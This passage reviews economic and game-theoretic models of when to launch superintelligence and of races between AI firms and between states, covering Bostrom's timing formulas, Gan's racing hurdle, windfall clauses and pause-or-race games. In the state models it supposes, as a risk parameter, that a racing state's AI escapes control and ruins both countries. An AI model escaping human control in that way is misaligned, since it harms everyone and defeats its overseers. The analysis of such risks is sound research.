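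The rule also requires that some sectors be unable to switch back, because otherwise there would be nothing to fear from trying the technology. The model assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be reasonable for misuse that experts can foresee, but it is doubtful for a system nobody has built yet. The rule also compares economies in which the new technology has the same lead over the old one. Faster growth widens that lead over time, which favours adoption, and this effect can be the stronger one in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman show only that faster growth means less adoption after some date.

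### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom's 2026 paper addresses a different question from his 2003 paper and reaches a very different answer. It adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. It also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the possibility that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease might expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of dying each day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day but offers many healthy years if it works. The patient may wait for a more skilful surgeon, though the disease could kill them first. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000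 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically.

The comparison leads to his go/no-go formula. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after, launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

risk of catastrophe < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, this gives the 97 percent cutoff. The cutoff rises to 98.6 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good, and to 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good. A launch that added only 20 years of life but doubled the quality of life would justify a risk of up to 67 percent. These figures are high for the same reason as Jones's cutoffs for longer lives.

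Bostrom's two papers disagree about delay because only one of them takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. If everyone who might ever live counts, a year's delay removes one year from a very long future. On the person-affecting view, the existing people who die during that year lose the entire prize. The loss from waiting then grows in proportion to the prize, so a longer life after the launch is no longer a reason to wait.

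### How falling risk limits what a prize can justify

In Bostrom's first timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year until launch, while safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and if it falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate, because fast progress soon makes the risk small and slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths during the wait.

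The table below shows the highest risk at which launching immediately is best, calculated from Bostrom's formulas. It uses his middle assumption that people discount future years by 3 percent a year.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Launch now or never | Risk falls by a tenth each year | Risk falls by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 44% | 15% | 3.2% |
| Twice as good | 72% | 25% | 5.3% |
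| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% | 6.9% |
| Infinitely good | 100% | 34% | 7.4% |

Discounting and the option to wait both lower the acceptable risk. Discounting alone lowers the cutoff from 97 percent to 44 percent, because most of the extra 1,360 years are too far in the future to count for much. The option to wait lowers it much further. If the choice is now or never, an infinitely good life justifies any risk short of certain death. If waiting is possible and the risk halves every year, the same prize justifies a risk of at most 7.4 percent. A larger prize still raises the acceptable risk in every column, as expected when people live good lives while they wait, but the maximum depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk.

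The calculations so far treat each extra year of healthy life as equally valuable. If each extra year adds less value than the one before, as with Bostrom's curvature of 0.26, it is best to wait a little longer. For example, if life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait increases from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

The death rate matters more than this curvature. The model's constant rate of 2.5 percent a year matches an average remaining life of 40 years, but only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are far from old age. The number of people who would die during a delay of a few years is therefore less than a third of the model's figure. At the lower rate, with no discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the highest risk that justifies an immediate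 launch drops from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, it drops from 25 percent to about 15 percent. The correction applies only to delays of a few years, because over decades the people now alive would age and die at a higher rate.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant pace. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system capable enough that its full deployment would count as the launch. Researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with, so progress is moderate. In Phase 2, the AGI exists but its developer hasn't deployed it widely. Researchers can probe it, try to correct its faults and use it in their own work.

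He expects Phase 2 to begin with weeks or months of rapid progress, in which the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year. The rate then drops to 25 percent for about a year, to 5 or 10 percent for several years, and to 2 percent after that. With life twice as good after launch and a 3 percent discount rate, his earlier formula implies that waiting through the first stage is worthwhile if the risk is above about 3 percent, through the second if it is above 12 percent, and through the third, assuming a 5 percent rate, only if it is above 37 percent.

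Suppose the first stretch lasts three months and the second a year. If the risk on arrival is 10 percent, the pause lasts three months and the risk at launch is 7 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the pause lasts about 13 months and the risk at launch is 12 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, the pause lasts 15 months and the developer launches with a 28 percent chance of killing everyone, because the remaining improvements would come too slowly to justify the deaths and delay from waiting longer.

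This schedule leads to Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a month of safety work achieves more once the system exists, it can make sense to hurry through Phase 1 and spend the time saved on a pause before deployment. In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive after five years by default, but the best plan is to launch it 1.3 years from now. The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress happening, and he gives plausible reasons to expect it but no measurements.

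Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In his last model, the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the chance of failing a safety test equals the true risk at that moment. Before any test, the average estimate is 50 percent. Passing one test at that point would lower it to about 20 percent, and failing one would raise it to about 80 percent. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. This helps only if test results can change the decision.

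Bostrom worries that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He worries least about a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and the pauses in the examples above last up to 15 months.

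### Objections and replies

In the Substack essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to establish the importance of future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly in the 2026 paper and adds that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström regards such statements as a way to deny responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

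Häggström also thinks the paper counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison is weak here, because each heart patient can refuse the operation, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk.

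Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Readers of the online version noticed that, in the go/no-go model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people, if the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous. The gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3 percent, about 250 million people, could rebuild, but nobody could after extinction.

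Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. The simple model leaves out diminishing value and the distribution of gains, which he treats elsewhere in the paper. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that the bargain would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but launching at high risk can also be optimal in his more elaborate models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in his first timing model is nine years from now, when the chance of extinction is still 32 percent.

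Bostrom had planned an impersonal analysis that would count future people, but he left it out to keep the paper from getting too long and admits he may never write it. In reply to critics, he said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but sees it as one voice in what he calls a moral parliament and thinks it is worth knowing what follows from it. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who won't be conceived for centuries. That is probably true, but the person-affecting view gives those people no weight at all.

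One reader proposed testing this by asking what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, the best launch date for existing people gives them an average of 774 more years of life. Giving up a tenth of that would let them wait about 13 years longer, which would cut the risk of extinction from 32 to about 16 percent. A fairly small concern for the future halves the risk because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date while the risk keeps falling.

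Readers also objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence, a possibility Bostrom does consider. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years, since no more people would die in that time than die in less than ten years today. When he lets the death rate collapse in Phase 2, the best pauses become longer, though not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate. His critics complain that he models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late.

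Longer life expectancy from ordinary medicine would change the timing models' results much more than it would change the 97 percent go/no-go cutoff. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, that cutoff would fall only to 86 percent. But with no discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the highest risk that justifies launching immediately would fall from 19 percent to about 4 percent, because people who expect to live another 200 years have time to wait for a safer system.

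## Competition models: firms racing for a prize only one can win

The timing models represent a rival as a fixed chance, each year, of losing the prize. But a real rival faces the same choice, and may hurry because the other firm is hurrying. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. In a race, the equilibrium can be far riskier than what any of the firms would choose without competitors.

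### What losing costs

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners on safety.

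On the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier, a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

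s = µ / (e × n),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

With two teams and a µ of 1, the earlier example, in which the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, gives a 37.5 percent risk of disaster. If only the winner's payoff doubles, to ten times the loser's, the risk rises to 44 percent. Making the prize even bigger adds little, because the risk can't exceed 50 percent unless enmity exceeds 1, which would mean that a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

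The number of teams and what they know about each other can matter more. The next table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
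| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes large risks when a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

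*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model from earlier work in which the size of the prize also cancels out. Two developers each decide whether to follow safety rules. A developer that ignores them moves s times as fast but loses everything with probability p. When the prize B is much larger than everyday profits, two safe developers expect B/2 each over the race. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each expects (1 − p) × s × B/2 over the same time. Safety is better for both when p is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads among developers only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Neither limit depends on B, as long as B is large enough to outweigh everyday profits. If ignoring the rules makes development 50 percent faster, developers tend to cut corners against their common interest when the risk is between 33 and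 78 percent.

### How much hazard a month's lead is worth

Gan lets companies choose how fast to go. Each company puts a constant share of its computing power into research that makes its AI more capable. A larger share brings forward the date T at which its AI surpasses the best human experts, but it leaves less time for safety research and usually raises the cumulative hazard, H. The company maximises the product of three factors:

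e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (wΠ + B).

The first factor is the chance that everyone survives. It uses the average hazard across all N companies because a catastrophe at any of them destroys them all. The second factor discounts later payoffs at rate r. In the third factor, B is the business every surviving company keeps, Π is the prize, and w is the company's chance of winning it.

A company's chance of winning depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. If κ is zero, the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were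 level.

Suppose N companies are tied in the race, and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Let V be the cumulative hazard this adds at that company.

1. The company accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the industry's hazard rises by V/N.
2. The company collects its payoff a month sooner, which raises the payoff by a fraction r.
3. Its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N². This raises its expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

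The company keeps speeding up until the cost in the first step equals the gains in the other two. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A company accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes at least that much hazard. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent a month and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, they all arrive together, so none can win the prize by being faster, and the rule counts the whole hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent a month.

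π is the prize's share of the industry's total value if the industry survives. With three companies and a π of one half, the prize is worth three times as much as one company's ordinary business, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. This is an enmity of 0.75 on the earlier scale.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
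| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize decided by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Even with tiny research shares, arrival comes within six years because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Much of the common rule's benefit depends on that long delay. A rule that could delay companies by only a year would still leave a 47 percent risk.

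The prize and the companies' existing businesses have opposite effects on π and on the risk. If the prize triples and the businesses stay the same, π rises to three quarters, research reaches the model's upper limit and the risk rises from 75 to 81 percent. If the businesses triple and the prize stays the same, π falls to a quarter and the risk falls to 49 percent. Gains the companies have already made therefore slow this race, provided that a catastrophe would destroy them.

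### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then sets κ so that this is their best choice. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward speed for companies to race this fast, but it can't show that they will.

Companies race because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which of these two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule's 6 percent. If each company first counts all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap for the contest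 to explain. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every private gain, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month and the common rule cuts the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second, and 44 percent on average. The calibration breaks down below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, because the reward for arriving sooner and the uncounted hazard would then push companies past the assumed speed even with no prize to win. If readers take the 5 to 10 percent medians from surveys of AI researchers as the full-speed risk, they therefore can't use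 this model to blame the race on the prize.

Gan also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, holds safety spending fixed, and doesn't let companies change speed when they see a rival pull ahead. Letting them react to each other can greatly change the results.

### Racing at an expected loss

Competition can make a company take a gamble that is worth less than what it already has. Imagine a company worth 50 today that would be worth 100 if it won the race and 5 if a rival did. Whoever wins, there is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. With no rival, the company would refuse to gamble, because a 40 percent chance of 100 is worth only 40. If a rival will go ahead regardless, the company can no longer be sure of keeping its 50. Staying out is then worth 40 percent of 5, or 2, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth 21.

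Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this pattern in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from building AGI until the market reaches a critical size, above which they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. The article suggests that this may be why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development.

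*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with tools that financial economists use to value the option to wait. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite a projected loss. The result requires a substantial prize for the winner and little for any firm that arrives later.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power, and the risk still rises with the number of companies. The two models have different implications for policy on resources, though. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in markets with few firms they can also make it safer, because developers have enough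 for both speed and safety. Restricting computing power in those markets could therefore increase the risk.

The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. One company's restraint improves its rivals' chances. If the prize is large, each rival already expects to collect much of it, so a further gain in its chances adds proportionally less and it slows down. If the prize is small, the closer contest between the remaining companies matters more and they speed up. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize three times as large as one company's ordinary business, which is the baseline. If one company cuts its research almost to nothing at that baseline, the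 others slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes hold back so that rivals will run the first experiments and reveal the dangers. A firm has this reason to wait only if it would survive the rival's failure and learn from it, so the argument applies better to serious accidents than to extinction.

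### When future profits hold firms back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that observe each other and can change their development speed at any time. Safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a certain capability, and this threshold rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Development carries no risk below the threshold, but above it a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but if both advance together, both earn more.

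Suppose that a year at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent, and that the safety threshold rises at half the top speed. Profits then grow by 5 percent a year if both firms race at top speed and by 2.5 percent if both keep to the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard doesn't depend on how far capability is ahead of safety, and there are three regions.

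| Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes for two level firms at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between 2.5% and 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The first limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. If the hazard is lower than that, racing is the better choice even for two firms that trust each other. The second limit is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is higher than that, slowing down for a while is the better choice even if the rival never slows. Between the limits, each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does. Both would be better off at that pace, but neither can bring this about alone, so they can get stuck in a race.

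Multiplying both firms' profits by ten leaves these limits unchanged, since they depend on how strongly profits respond to capability. If a year of the rival's progress cost a firm 19 percent of its profit instead of 15, the lower limit would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, and pacing would be stable at much lower hazards, because two firms that mostly take profits from each other gain little by racing together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a bigger gap between winner and loser always raises the risk, because each team decides once and can't respond to a rival's move.

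If the hazard increases as capability outgrows safety, patient firms are more likely to pace themselves because they give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. Profit growth that doesn't depend on either firm's capability works mathematically like a lower discount rate, so it also favours pacing. Forecasts of enormous AI profits can therefore encourage restraint in a firm that expects to earn them without hurrying, since it has more to protect, or haste in a firm that can earn them only by getting ahead of its rival.

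The good outcome depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth and exposes the firms to too much danger, so the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy. The model should therefore be less reassuring to anyone who thinks AI capability already far exceeds safety.

Pacing also depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a rival can observe a firm's progress. A firm can use the lag to build a lead that its rival discovers too late. In the example above, with a 10 percent discount rate and a hazard of 3 percent a year, their formula implies that pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds about 11 months. At 5 percent, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 4.7 years. Fudenberg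 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. If firms learn of a rival's decisions too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, this happens in every equilibrium. Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team makes a single choice, so it can use news of a close rival only to cut safety. Faster news can help in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that can respond later can use it to reward restraint.

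### Sharing the prize

Another way to slow a race is to make losing less bad. Under a windfall clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, AI developers commit in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. The original aim was fairness, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and shows that it can also make a race safer.

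Suppose all capabilities are public, and the leading team has a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8. Its best level of safety is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Now suppose every team has pledged half the prize to good causes and values each donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and a rival's success is worth 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, up from 0.2. The loser now gets half as much as the winner instead of a fifth, so the effective enmity is 0.5. The leader's best level of safety rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 percent.

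The pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though the leader gives away half of its winnings. The other teams' expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because there is more safety to gain. Learning who is ahead rarely makes a firm want to leave.

The scheme works only if firms care about the donations, since a firm that valued them at nothing would still see winning as five times as good as losing. The winner must also keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a huge windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. To get firms to sign, they suggest a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor joins.

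Sharing the prize directly among competitors would have a similar effect without relying on generosity. If the companies in Gan's model agreed to divide half of the prize equally, whoever won, the contested part would shrink to a quarter of the industry's value and the risk would again fall to 49 percent. Such an agreement might conflict with competition law, and a leader confident of winning would have little reason to sign it.

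### Losses a company never pays

The owners of a limited-liability company can lose no more than they have invested. If an accident does more damage than the company is worth, the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. This makes large gambles more attractive to the owners, because they collect the whole prize but bear only part of the damage.

The table below extends the earlier example of a company with a safe 10, where value is proportional to money. It shows the company's break-even risk if it can lose only the 10 and if it had to pay for all the harm a disaster does to others.

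| Prize | Harm to others | Break-even risk, all harm paid | Break-even risk, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 52% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 99% |

Under limited liability, the acceptable risk depends only on the prize and the company's current worth. In the last row, the prize and the harm are both ten times as large as in the first. A company that paid for all the harm it caused would still accept a risk of only about 10 percent, but a company with limited liability would accept 99 percent. If more powerful AI is both more profitable and more destructive, a growing prize widens the gap between the risk owners should accept for their own sake and the risk that would be acceptable if they counted everyone's losses. Profits already earned narrow the gap, because the courts can take more from a richer company.

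The racing models assume an extreme form of this protection, because each company loses only its own future in a catastrophe. This assumption has a large effect on the results. If each company in Gan's model also counted harm to others worth nine times its own stake, its loss from a catastrophe would be ten times as large, and the racing hurdle would fall to a tenth, about 0.83 percent a month. That is close to the 0.75 percent hurdle when the prize is a lottery, for which the risk is 12 percent.

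Courts can't collect damages after humans go extinct, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could still reduce the risk of extinction. The failures that could cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters, and a developer can't know in advance which would occur. Fear of being sued over a smaller disaster would then deter launches that might cause extinction. The argument works only if the lawsuit adds to the company's losses. A small company chasing an enormous prize already expects a serious accident to bankrupt it, so damages it could never pay give it no further reason to wait.

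## Strategic models: states seeking a decisive advantage

At worst, a company that loses the race for advanced AI goes out of business, and limited liability protects its owners from further losses. But if a rival state were first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, the losing state might stay independent only for as long as the winner allowed. No court or insurer could compensate it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an international system with no central authority, in which each state relies on its own strength because it can't count on help.

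The winner might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals, and the loser might be left with almost nothing. Both possibilities raise the stake. As with racing companies, a state that holds back can't be sure of keeping its fallback, which raises its break-even risk.

### A choice between pausing and racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each choose to pause or race. If a state pauses, its AI is safe when it arrives. If it races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. Most of the seven authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

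The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **Winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C)** is what a catastrophe costs both states, on the same scale. It can be greater than 1.
- **Capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **Technological uncertainty** measures how loosely that lead determines who wins.

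Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's effective lead. When the uncertainty is 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues use, their formulas reduce to two conditions. A state should pause if

1 + C ≥ 5.2 × W × (its chance of losing), when its rival pauses, and

1 + C ≥ 19.7 × W × (its chance of losing), when its rival races.

The chance of losing is the one the state would face if both states made the same choice. The left side is the difference in value between a safe win (1) and a catastrophe (−C). The second condition is much harder to meet because a state that pauses alone gives its rival the extra speed.

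If C is high enough, both states pause. If it is low compared with W, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these cases there can be a trust problem, in which each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would otherwise race. When one state is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races alone for a chance to overtake.

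In the next table, C stays at 1 and W increases. The leader wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

| W | Laggard's payoff, both pause | Laggard's payoff, racing alone | Leader's payoff, pausing while the laggard races | Leader's payoff, both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.68 | Both pause |
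| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.66 | Both pause |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | Laggard races alone |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Laggard races alone |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Both race |

The laggard switches from pausing to racing when W passes 0.44, which raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 6 percent. The leader switches when W passes 0.85, which raises the chance to 15 percent. Two evenly matched states with the same C would be certain to pause only if W were below 0.20. They would have a trust problem between 0.20 and 0.77, and would race above 0.77.

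Lowering W makes a mutual pause stable at lower values of C. For two evenly matched states, a pause is stable at W = 1 only if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At W = 0.7, a C of 0.8 is enough. Greater uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because a small burst of speed then has less effect on who wins.

The 15 percent figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that the median estimate for extinction in surveys of AI researchers is usually about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. The figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. For level states at W = 1, the trust problem arises for values of C from 2.9 to 5.2 if racing carries a 5 percent risk, and from 0.6 to 21 if it carries a 30 percent risk. More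 dangerous racing makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but a lone pause harder, since the rival gains more from cutting corners. The assumption that a pause removes all the danger also favours pausing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public have grown more worried since 2023. They cite open letters, polls and the new national AI safety institutes. But people may say they are worried because they think a catastrophe is likely, which is different from C, and their estimates of W may be rising as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which amounts to setting W at 1. For level states, an increase in W from 0.7 to 1 would cancel the effect of doubling C from 0.8 to 1.6.

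### Whether the first superintelligence wins everything

The case for a high W comes partly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of one of the growth models above. In a 2024 essay, he argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen. Superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so it could produce several new weapons at once. Some might give a state great power without threatening its rivals' nuclear forces. Others could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or stop every missile, leaving rivals unable to retaliate. They call this a "strategic monopoly" and compare the winner's position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

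Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI capability would give this much power. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country using today's systems but not a country a few months behind. A decisive advantage would then require a very long lead, and there are several reasons to think that a long lead is hard to get:

- Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up is cheaper than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its own system on the answers of the leader's.
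- Spies can steal the trained model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states, AI companies are at about level two or three.
- Armies need large numbers of weapons as well as clever designs, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.
- Rivals who see defeat coming can sabotage or bomb the data centres.

The usual reply is that AI systems might improve one another so quickly that a lead of months becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make it harder for people to stay in control, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage, though they say none of their points is conclusive. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but they also warn that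 false fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Dung also co-wrote Rendall and colleagues' survey and Roussel and colleagues' model, so these opinions are not independent.

Nobody can measure W before someone builds such a system, so states have to act on a guess. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each payoff is linear in W, so a state that is unsure can use its average estimate. Suppose the laggard in the table sees a 30 percent chance that winning is completely decisive (W = 1) and otherwise expects a W of 0.3. Its average estimate is 0.51, above its switching point of 0.44, so it would still race against a leader that paused. It would pause only if it put the chance of total dominance below about 20 percent. Doubts like those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum help prevent a race only if they are strong enough to push the average below the switching point.

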